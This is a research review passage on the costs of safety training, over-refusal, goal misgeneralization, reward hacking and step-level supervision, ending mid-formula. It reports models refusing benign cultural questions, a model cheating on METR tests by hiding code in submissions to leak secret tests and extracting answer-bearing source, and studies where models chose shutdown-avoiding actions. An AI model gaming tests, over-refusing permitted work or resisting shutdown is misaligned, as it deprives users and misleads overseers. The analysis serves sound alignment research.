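Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured a much larger loss. They took s1.1-32B, an open model that had already learned to reason at length, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, going through the set five times. In one version, a short fixed thought came before each refusal. In the other, the model saw long reasoning before the answer. They then tested it on mathematics and science, and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions:

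| Version | Average test score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals lowered the model's performance by more than learning to reason had raised it. But reasoning training had more than tripled the rate of harmful answers, so each kind of training damaged what the model had learned before. One would expect this if new training overwrites old habits, whether or not it concerns safety.

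A larger loss in ability also did not always bring a larger gain in safety. Another reasoning model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on the science test after training on reasoned refusals, and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point, while its share of harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. The reasoned refusals came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar text may have disrupted DeepSeek32B less.

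The experiment lacks an important control, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts and fixed answers. If that model lost as much ability, the refusals would not be the cause. A developer would also rarely train on refusals alone. In the last round of its own training of R1, DeepSeek rewarded harmless answers as well as correct ones, and the model's scores in mathematics, science and programming rose slightly.

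Small differences deserve little weight. One of the three tests, AIME, has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% after training on reasoned refusals amounts to three problems. Papers in this field rarely report uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

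### Refusing harmless requests

Some models refuse questions that they could answer safely. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions, such as those on domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of benign ones, such as how important family is. The researchers call this gap of 11.5 percentage points a safety tax, but it is a difference between two kinds of question, not between a model before and after training.

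In the same study, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model refused 9% of sensitive questions after learning from examples, 19% after preference training and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the surveys, the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. A test that counted refusals as errors would have shown a falling score, even though the remaining answers had not become less accurate.

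To distinguish refusal from missing knowledge, Zahraei and colleagues examined the probabilities a model gave to the permitted answers just as it began to refuse. On sensitive questions, these hidden answers agreed with the surveys slightly better than the answers models gave freely (0.718 compared with 0.690). The difference is small, rests on 29 questions, and did not hold on average in a broader set of 222. Stronger evidence comes from their intervention, in which adjusting one direction in a network's internal activity could move its refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and removing that direction let the model give an answer it had already encoded.

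Refusals did not explain every failure. Of the 29 sensitive questions, 11 fitted the pattern of withheld knowledge. On another nine, mostly about equality between men and women, models answered readily but wrongly, so removing the refusals would not have helped.

Model size did not predict the gap in refusals. The correlation was 0.17, though 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. The researchers conclude that the training recipe matters instead, and the rise in refusals from one training stage to the next supports this, since model size stayed the same. One Arabic-language model with 7 billion parameters had a gap of 37.6 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had almost none and gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions.

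### Answering in a different style

A model can also comply but give a less useful answer. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) removed the refusal direction from copies of four open models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, and compared the copies with the originals. They used questions that look dangerous but are not, similar to asking how to kill a frozen computer program. They argue that ordinary benchmarks rarely trigger a model's safety training, so lower scores on those benchmarks mostly reflect side effects such as forgetting.

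Another language model judged which of the two answers was more helpful. On the hardest set of questions, refusals explained most of the original models' losses. On the two easier sets, both versions refused about equally often in most cases, yet the difference in helpfulness remained. When both versions complied, the judge most often based its choice on practical detail and coverage, followed by accuracy and clarity, none of which a count of refusals would measure.

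The loss was usually larger in other languages than in English, except in Qwen3, where English had the largest. To check that this result did not come from removing the refusal direction, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 base model on the same 60,000 examples in several languages, plus 20,000 English safety examples for one copy and 20,000 ordinary examples for the other. The judge preferred the copy without safety data in 58% of the English comparisons but 42% of those in four other languages. The English loss therefore appeared again, though it was modest, and there may have been no loss in the other languages.

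### Forgetting and how to reduce it

Forgetting happens when training on new material changes parameters that an old skill depends on. If so, a method that protects the old skill should bring the score back without making the model less safe. Sun and colleagues tested such a method, called gradient projection. A gradient is the list of small parameter changes that would raise a model's error fastest, and training moves in the opposite direction. Before each safety update, their method removes the part of the safety gradient $g$ that would affect general skills:

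$$\tilde g=g-U(U^{\top}g)$$

Here the columns of $U$ are directions, each of length 1, that span the gradients for a few hundred examples of general tasks.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety gradient is $(3,4)$ and the gradient for general tasks is $(-1,0)$. A small step of size $\eta$ against the safety gradient changes the parameters by $-\eta(3,4)$, which raises the general error by about $3\eta$. Projection changes the safety gradient to $(0,4)$, and a step against this new gradient leaves the general error unchanged if the step is very small. However, the safety error then falls by about $16\eta$ per step instead of $25\eta$.

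Sun and colleagues gave Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, safety training from examples and then from preferences. They compared projection with two older remedies: averaging the parameters from before and after training, and mixing in general data. The table shows scores for resisting harmful requests, for knowledge (the MMLU test) and for following precise instructions (IFEval), all in per cent:

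| Version | Resisting harmful requests | Knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| With averaged parameters | 83.3 | 70.2 | 62.1 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.7 | 66.7 | 59.2 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 70.0 | 57.7 |

Ordinary safety training hardly affected knowledge but cut the model's score for following instructions by more than a third. Averaging recovered the most of that score but lost more safety. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, projection recovered 12 of the 12.4 points lost on following instructions and slightly raised resistance to harmful requests, though knowledge fell by another 1.5 points. Qwen could therefore have reached that level of safety with almost none of the loss in following instructions.

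The earlier *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) ranks the remedies differently. It found that averaging parameters gave the best balance between preference reward and forgetting, ahead of replaying old data. Forgetting grew as a model earned more of the reward. Projection depends on choosing the right skills to protect. When Sun and colleagues used only examples of helpful answers, the Qwen model recovered little of its lost ability to recall facts. Llama's score for following instructions still fell to 17% when training was limited to a small set of added parameters. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another approach, freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

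Training a model on a new task can make it less safe. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model got better at arithmetic but also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities. In a second experiment, they trained a Qwen model to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep its other behaviour unchanged, using about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing in those examples didn't help unless they were given more weight, and then the model learned less of the new task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better balance between learning the task and preserving other behaviour, but every method involved some trade-off.

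### Is any ability really lost?

None of these experiments completely separates real loss of ability from refusals, changes of style and avoidable forgetting. The 10-point drop that remained in Llama's score after projection is at most an upper limit on the real loss, because a better method might recover more of it. Part of the drop may also be a change in how the model answers, since protecting examples of helpful answers protects a way of answering as well as a skill.

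Another check is to retrain the model briefly. After learning to favour one side of a value disagreement, Dierking and colleagues' models failed to recognise the other side's answers, which is more serious than declining to give them. Brief retraining restored much of what the models had lost, so even this kind of loss can be largely reversible.

Human feedback can also make an ability easier to use. Bai and colleagues found that preference training improved the larger models only when the prompt contained no worked examples. A base model can often work out from examples what the user wants, so the training probably helped the models recognise the task rather than giving them new knowledge. The difference is large for users. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had examples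 in its prompt. He adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which might have drawbacks of their own.

### From small open models to frontier models

Frontier models probably forget less from safety training than small open models do. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that safety research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Size may not be the main reason, though. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on safety examples, instruction-following scores fell by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points respectively, so the loss did not shrink steadily with size. The narrow training data seem more important. Academic experiments often fine-tune a finished model on a few thousand safety examples, whereas a developer can mix safety with other training throughout.

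Refusals and less detailed answers may carry over more readily, because they depend on what developers reward. Yoon and colleagues found both in models with up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-5's results suggest that a developer can largely avoid excessive refusal on one kind of question, but outsiders can't tell how because GPT-5's training is not public. They also can't measure its alignment tax directly, because they would need the same model without safety training.

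## What does a system learn where the guidance is silent?

Guidance can reduce variety and cause unnecessary refusals, but leaving it out also has drawbacks, because a trained system still does something in situations its designers never thought about. Its behaviour there depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, and partly on chance.

### Many models with the same score

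Engineers usually judge a trained model on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that all do equally well on this test. These models can behave very differently once conditions change, though engineers often treat them as interchangeable. The paper presents underspecification as a key reason why models that tested well do badly in practice.

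One of its examples is an epidemic. In a standard model, the infected share of the population, $I$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta S I-\frac{I}{D}$$

where $S$ is the share who can still catch the disease, $\beta$ is how many people a carrier would infect per day if nobody were immune, and $D$ is the average number of days a carrier stays infectious. At the start $S$ is close to 1, so infections grow at a daily rate of $\beta-1/D$, and early case counts reveal only this difference. Two invented diseases show how much that leaves open:

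| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per carrier per day ($\beta$) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Days infectious ($D$) | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth per day | 10% | 10% |
| Share infected at the peak | 15% | 1.5% |
| Share infected by the end | 80% | 31% |

Both diseases fit the case counts from the first weeks equally well, and more counts from those weeks wouldn't tell them apart. A doctor who knew how long patients stay infectious could tell them apart with that one number, and adding it would not worsen the model's fit to the early cases.

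Neural networks have so many parameters that training usually leaves much of their behaviour undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-labelling networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. If two of these networks label an unusual picture differently, the difference comes from chance, because both received the same human guidance.

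When training is underspecified, many solutions tie for the best score, and a requirement that selects some of them need not lower that score. D'Amour and colleagues make this point about building credible assumptions into a model. The score is unaffected only if at least one of the tied solutions meets the requirement and training can find it. Similarly, a safety budget doesn't lower the score if the best policy already meets it.

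### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. The agent became good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

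The reward was correct, but on the training levels an agent could earn it by pursuing either "get the coin" or "go right". Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

Success rates alone can hide the problem. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A simple baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so the 59% is weak evidence that the first agent had partly learned the intended goal.

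Langosco and colleagues then varied the training levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour on the test levels, and more random placement helped further. The incentive behind this change is surprisingly small. If an agent that runs right collects a moved coin 59% of the time and never dies, its average reward is

$$0.98\times10+0.02\times0.59\times10\approx9.92$$

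compared with 10 for an agent that goes for the coin. That difference of less than 1% was enough to change what the agent learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another group, repeated the experiment and found that the coin didn't even have to appear everywhere in training. An agent trained with coins spread across the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins elsewhere.

Varying the coin's position is additional guidance, because a person has to notice which two goals the training levels fail to distinguish and change the levels to separate them. This guidance widened the range of situations in which the agent did what its designers wanted. The original levels already varied in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to jump and dodge but gave it no information about the coin.

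This may be why the agent's skills carried over when its goal did not. An agent is penalized for falling into lava in every level, whatever it is trying to reach, so nearly all its experience improves its jumping. Only levels with a moved coin can correct its goal. The agent therefore gets a lot of practice in general skills without designers planning for it, but they have to provide evidence about the goal deliberately.

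A little variety in training isn't always enough to teach the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small area around the corner, the agent still relied on location, and it stopped doing so only when the area was quite large. In another maze, the target during training was a yellow line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made colour more important than shape, and a designer who wanted it to find lines would have had to show it lines in other colours.

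### Scoring without solving

The agent that ran past the coin scored badly on its own reward once the coin moved. Reward hacking is a different failure because the system scores well on the reward as written, as the bicycle rider did by riding in circles. Reward hacking also distorts measurements of what a system can do.

Suppose a programming task pays 1 if the code passes a set of tests. A model can solve the problem honestly 30% of the time, but an exploit, such as reading the expected answers from a hidden file, works 90% of the time. At first the model tries the exploit in only 1% of attempts. If training can only change how often it takes each approach, and uses a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by

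$$e^{(0.9-0.3)/0.1}\approx403$$

The odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 4 to 1, so the trained model uses the exploit in 80% of its attempts. Its score rises from 31% to 78%, although it is no better at programming. If the developer then closes the loophole, the score falls to 30%. Someone who compared only the scores before and after the repair would conclude that the extra guidance had removed most of the model's ability.

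A similar ambiguity affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released to selected partners in June 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

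Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the three results that METR obtained from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The middle one had an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because leaving out the cheating attempts removed much of the data on long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

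Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. Four succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and three fail. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the testers discard those attempts. The model's horizon is below eight hours under the first rule and above eight hours under the other two. Reclassifying a handful of attempts can change the estimate substantially when only a few tasks are long enough to test a strong model.

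None of the three rules measures what the model would have done without the exploits. Counting attempts that used exploits as failures probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model the same credit for finding an answer as for working it out. METR also thinks that the prompts in its test software can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

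### Fitting a flawed reward too closely, or not closely enough

If a reward has loopholes, longer training gives a system more chances to find them. One response is to stop the system's goals from changing once they seem good enough. Steven Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that this replaces one set of problems with another.

Byrnes considers a hypothetical future system that learns somewhat as a brain does, through two separate processes, one that builds knowledge of the world and one that uses rewards to adjust what the system wants. When someone learns that a café has moved, only their knowledge changes, but when they try its coffee and love it, they acquire a new desire. In the imagined system, the second process brings desires closer and closer to whatever the reward function actually measures. If the reward includes people's approval, a capable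 enough system could find that coercing people into approving earns more reward than helping them.

Engineers have standard ways to stop a model from fitting its data too closely, such as ending training early or penalising complicated solutions. These methods work when the intended solution is simpler than the unwanted ones. Byrnes doubts that this holds for goals. "Don't mislead people" may be no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require the system to keep track of what others believe. He expects a system to learn the second rule first, because being caught immediately changes how people react. Ending training early would then preserve the wrong rule.

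A more selective approach would block only some changes to the system's desires. Designers might strengthen a desire for something like human flourishing and prevent any other desire from outweighing it. Byrnes thinks this need not reduce capability much, because the system could still learn about the world and make plans. Some useful habits might depend on new desires, but designers could keep those desires weak.

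The drawback is that the reward then no longer determines the result. The system's eventual desires depend on which ones it happened to form first, and so on its early experiences and perhaps even its random seed. Byrnes calls this path-dependence and considers it a smaller problem than how a concept such as flourishing or helpfulness will apply in situations unlike any the system has met. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith is helpful in some senses of the word and unhelpful in others. A person can think about such a case and consult their own moral reactions, but a system that learned the concept from examples might settle the question almost at random.

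Byrnes describes goal misgeneralization as a failure to update a system's desires enough, and reward hacking as a failure in which updates make them worse. The CoinRun agent fits the first description because it never trained on a level that would have corrected its preference for going right. Such levels could be added to its training, but Byrnes has in mind systems that would create situations nobody could have prepared examples for.

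It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models. One commenter on the post pointed out that current models can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral questions, drawing on human writing and their later training. Byrnes anticipates this objection in the post. He argues that strange scenarios aren't new to a model trained on a lot of science fiction, so its good answers are weak evidence of how it would handle a world that has truly changed. The disagreement is about how well human writing prepares a model for such a world, and testing models on questions invented today can't fully settle it. Byrnes doesn't offer a solution to the dilemma.

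### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training can also change behaviour in situations unlike any in the training examples. For instance, a model trained on Azarbal and colleagues' arithmetic conversations learned to agree with users' mistakes on other subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more alarming case, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained an otherwise well-behaved model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with undisclosed security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

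A plausible explanation for why a narrow dataset leads to broad behaviour is underspecification, meaning that the data fit several different dispositions. A careless programmer, a malicious one and an assistant that generally wishes people harm could all write the same insecure code. The examples don't show which of these the model should become, and a general disposition may be easier for it to learn than a habit confined to code.

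Reward hacking can spread in a similar way. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to exploit its training tasks also misbehaved in other ways, and that changing the instructions it received during training limited the spread. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that emergent misalignment can arise in realistic post-training.

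The change of instructions is a form of inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, and the developer removes this prompt before people use the model. Using an exploit that the prompt allows is consistent with being an obedient assistant, whereas using it without permission is evidence of an assistant that breaks rules when it can. The action and the reward are the same in both cases, but the extra sentence of guidance changes what the model is likely to learn from them. Training still rewards the exploit, so the developer also has to fix the task.

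Tice and colleagues studied an earlier stage of training, pretraining. The data used at this stage includes a lot of text about AI systems, from news reports to stories about murderous computers, and they tested whether this text affects how language models behave as AI assistants. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI. For two others, they kept this text and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either well or badly.

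They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action usually offered an advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered the same situations as the first set of questions, which came from articles and podcasts, but not those in the second set, from textbooks. The models chose the bad action this often:

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
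|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model in the second row is the closest to one whose guidance didn't cover AI. It did better than the model trained on ordinary text, but much worse than the one that had seen good examples. The last model's improvement on textbook questions shows that it had learned more than answers to the situations in its documents.

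High scores such as 45% or 51% may indicate that a model had no firm tendency, rather than that it had learned to behave badly. Random guessing would give 50%, and so would always choosing the first option, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. The test also covered only choices in short written scenarios, which are much easier to study than behaviour over a long task.

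The effect survived further training. All the models went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The post-training included about 176,000 safety examples, but these mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests from users. They had little to do with deception or seeking power, which the test measured, so the documents used in earlier training could still influence behaviour in those areas.

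Tice and colleagues also found that training on documents about well-behaved AI did not protect their models against emergent misalignment. Average scores on seven ordinary tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when in training the documents appeared. In one version, the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%, while in another a mathematics score rose from 35% to 37%. Each full run was too expensive to repeat with other random seeds, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also did not train a comparison model on the same quantity of neutral artificial text, so they could not tell whether the lower average came from the safety content or just from changing the mixture of training data.

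### Are principles better than examples?

An example can fit several reasons for the same action, so developers might do better to state the reason. The CoinRun agent could have gone right to reach the coin or to reach the wall, but the sentence "collect the coin" fits only the first. A written principle can also cover cases that nobody has thought to demonstrate. But the system has to interpret the principle, and Byrnes's worry about helpfulness applies to any principle that uses the word.

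Training on principles usually involves training on examples too. When one model grades another's answers against a list of principles, the model being trained still learns from particular answers to particular requests. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that such training would benefit from a wider range of requests. The post gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks from ones with three and five prongs. It has a fair chance of recognising a fork with four prongs, but may well fail with two or six. A model trained on principles only in ordinary chats might likewise fail when it first has to decide whether to copy itself out of its developer's control. The post therefore recommends training on such decisions directly and varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the length and setting of a request.

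The same post warns that a principle can conflict with the rest of a model's training. A system might learn to seek power in thousands of tasks and then, at the end, learn to conclude that it is a helpful assistant that would never do so. If it reasons well, it might decide that this conclusion is mistaken. The statement of principle would then give its developers false confidence.

Results from 2025 and 2026 only tentatively support giving reasons. In Huang and colleagues' study, training on refusals that gave reasons reduced the main model's ability less than training on refusals without reasons, but it also prevented fewer harmful answers. Another model generated the reasoning without following a fixed set of principles, so the comparison is really between short and long examples.

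The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* combined both kinds of guidance. Each described an AI system in a particular situation and explained why it had rejected the alternative. Their effect carried over to new situations, but the experiment can't show whether the cases or the explanations were responsible. Tice and colleagues also did not test the methods that companies use to train models on written principles. A direct test would train two models on the same situations and choices, with the same amount of text, but include the reasons in only one model's training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* notes that little research has yet tested how the breadth of training affects alignment.

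Tice and colleagues also found that a roughly tenfold difference in the amount of guidance had little effect. Models trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, spread throughout pretraining, chose the bad action 13.2% of the time after post-training. Models trained on only 500 million tokens of these documents, at the very end of pretraining, did so 15.2% of the time. Similarly, moving the coin in one level out of fifty did more for the CoinRun agent than any number of new layouts with the coin in its usual place. How broadly a system learns depends more on which of the remaining solutions the guidance distinguishes between than on the amount of guidance, so a small addition can make a system's good behaviour broader if it rules out a relevant mistake.

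## Is it costlier to supervise the steps than the result?

A wrong method can produce a correct answer, just as an agent that always runs to the right still collects a coin at the right-hand end of the level. Feedback on each step of a solution can distinguish a correct method from a wrong one, but someone has to provide it. Giving this feedback costs far more than checking final answers if a computer can check them, and about the same if people have to.

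### One sum, marked in two ways

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes to get 1/4. The answer is right but the method is wrong, since striking out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. An outcome reward would give the first answer full marks and make the model more likely to strike out digits in future. A person marking the steps would reject the method straight away.

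Outcome rewards can still correct this habit if the model practises on enough different sums. Cancelling the last digit of the top number against the first digit of the bottom one works for only four fractions smaller than 1 in which both numbers have two digits, so the model would soon get wrong answers and earn less reward.

People who mark steps can also reject a correct method because it is unfamiliar. In base 4, 16 is written as 100 and 64 as 1000, so a model could validly strike out two zeros from each and get 1/10, which is a quarter in base 4. A marker in a hurry might mistake this for the error of striking out the sixes, and training would then discourage a correct method that would have earned an outcome reward.

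Supervising the steps also takes much more labour than supervising the result. For an outcome reward, someone supplies one correct answer per question, and a computer can compare it with any number of attempts. If a model writes 16 solutions of eight steps each, marking every step takes 128 judgements, and another 16 solutions of the same length need 128 more.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on primary school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. One version started with five worked examples in its prompt and trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to copy solutions written by people, which the researchers count as process supervision because it covers every step. Each version then wrote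 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers chose among them by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model, and people checked the reasoning behind a sample of the right answers:

| Training | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copied human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
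| Rewarded for right answers | Reward model trained on results | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copied human solutions | Reward model trained on results | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copied human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Copying human solutions barely reduced the number of wrong answers but greatly reduced faulty reasoning. For example, one model trained on results wrote that there are two days in a day but still got the right number of face masks. Training on results needed much less human input, with people supplying one to four tokens per question instead of hundreds. The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy, however. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

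The reward model trained on results also learned to assess the steps. Its predictions matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They caution that this may not hold outside mathematics, because in other fields a bad step can help to get a good result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users might receive higher satisfaction ratings.

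The researchers also tested the models on harder problems from another collection. All the models got 60 to 70% of these wrong, with no clear difference between the kinds of supervision. There was therefore no sign that step feedback had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used much more human feedback and harder, competition-style problems. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, about 67 steps per problem. A model based on GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked one solution per problem. The reward model trained on steps picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The one trained on results did so for 72.4%, and taking the most common answer was right for 69.6%. On 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics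 and chemistry exams, the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3% respectively.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using their best step-trained model in place of human markers. Models trained on step marks did better than those trained on result labels at every amount of data. If a ten-step solution is wrong, only step marks show where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues had too few step marks to see much difference in final answers.

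They also tried to avoid penalising unfamiliar methods. They gave their markers the correct final answer but no reference solution, which might have biased the markers towards one approach. Uesato and colleagues had given their markers a reference solution.

Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, a person can only tell whether a solution is correct by looking for its first mistake. Judging the result then takes about as much work as marking the steps up to that mistake. Outcome rewards therefore save a lot of human work only when a computer can check the answers.

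### A negative alignment tax?

Safety researchers already preferred process supervision because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas an outcome reward may reinforce any method that works. In this case, process supervision also found more right answers, so OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the results, described a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain".

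A commenter on a forum post titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected that Lightman and colleagues' experiments measured ability and didn't test whether the method made anything safer. The experiments showed that marking individual steps produces a reward model that is better at judging finished solutions. But Lightman and colleagues never used their reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show how that training would affect it.

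In 2025, DeepSeek got strong reasoning from its R1 models mainly with outcome rewards, after trying process supervision and abandoning it. The scale of the training helps explain this choice. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 16 answers per question, so even one question per step would have produced more than 166,000 answers. That is over twice as many as Lightman and colleagues' markers had read, and a computer could check them at almost no cost.

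DeepSeek's success meant that developers could get high performance in mathematics and programming without paying for step marks, so process supervision lost much of its commercial appeal. It doesn't contradict the earlier results, because nobody trained a matching model on an equal number of reliable step marks. According to Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, most reinforcement learning for reasoning now relies on outcome rewards. They note that a solution with nine good steps and one bad one still earns nothing for the good ones.

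### Step marks without people

Researchers have tried to get step marks more cheaply. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method that has a model continue from a given step many times and uses the results to estimate how good the step was. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step might score 0.75. This requires no human markers, but it can have the same fault as outcome rewards. In the sum above, every sensible continuation after striking out the sixes would end with the correct answer of 1/4, so the bad step would get a perfect score.

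*LeanPRM* takes its step marks from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language. A proof checker would reject the cancelled sixes and could accept the solution in base 4, however unusual it looked. But a person or program first has to translate the reasoning into a form that Lean can check.

A learned judge of steps also gives the model it trains something new to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that such judges help a model learn which steps deserve credit, but that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that process reward models bring back a learned judge that models can fool and people can't easily inspect, after checkable outcome rewards had removed the need for one. The paper proposes replacing the judge, where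 possible, with automatic checks that each step of a program takes and returns the right kind of data.

Learned judges also tend to work best on the kind of problem they trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing judges usually fail to generalise to mathematics harder than two standard collections, and do worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step checking to laboratory protocols in biology, and *PRO-Step* (2026) extends it to questions that require looking up documents. But *PRO-Step* notes that research still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. When a model looks something up, a judge must also check whether the document supports the model's conclusion. Step marks are therefore easiest to automate in fields where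 answers are already easy to check.

### Approval in place of consequences

Grading a system's steps doesn't stop it from exploiting its reward if training also rewards later outcomes. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied cases where an early action looks harmless but sets up a later exploit. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), shortens the time horizon over which training optimizes reward.

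Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ to maximise the immediate reward plus all the rewards expected afterwards:

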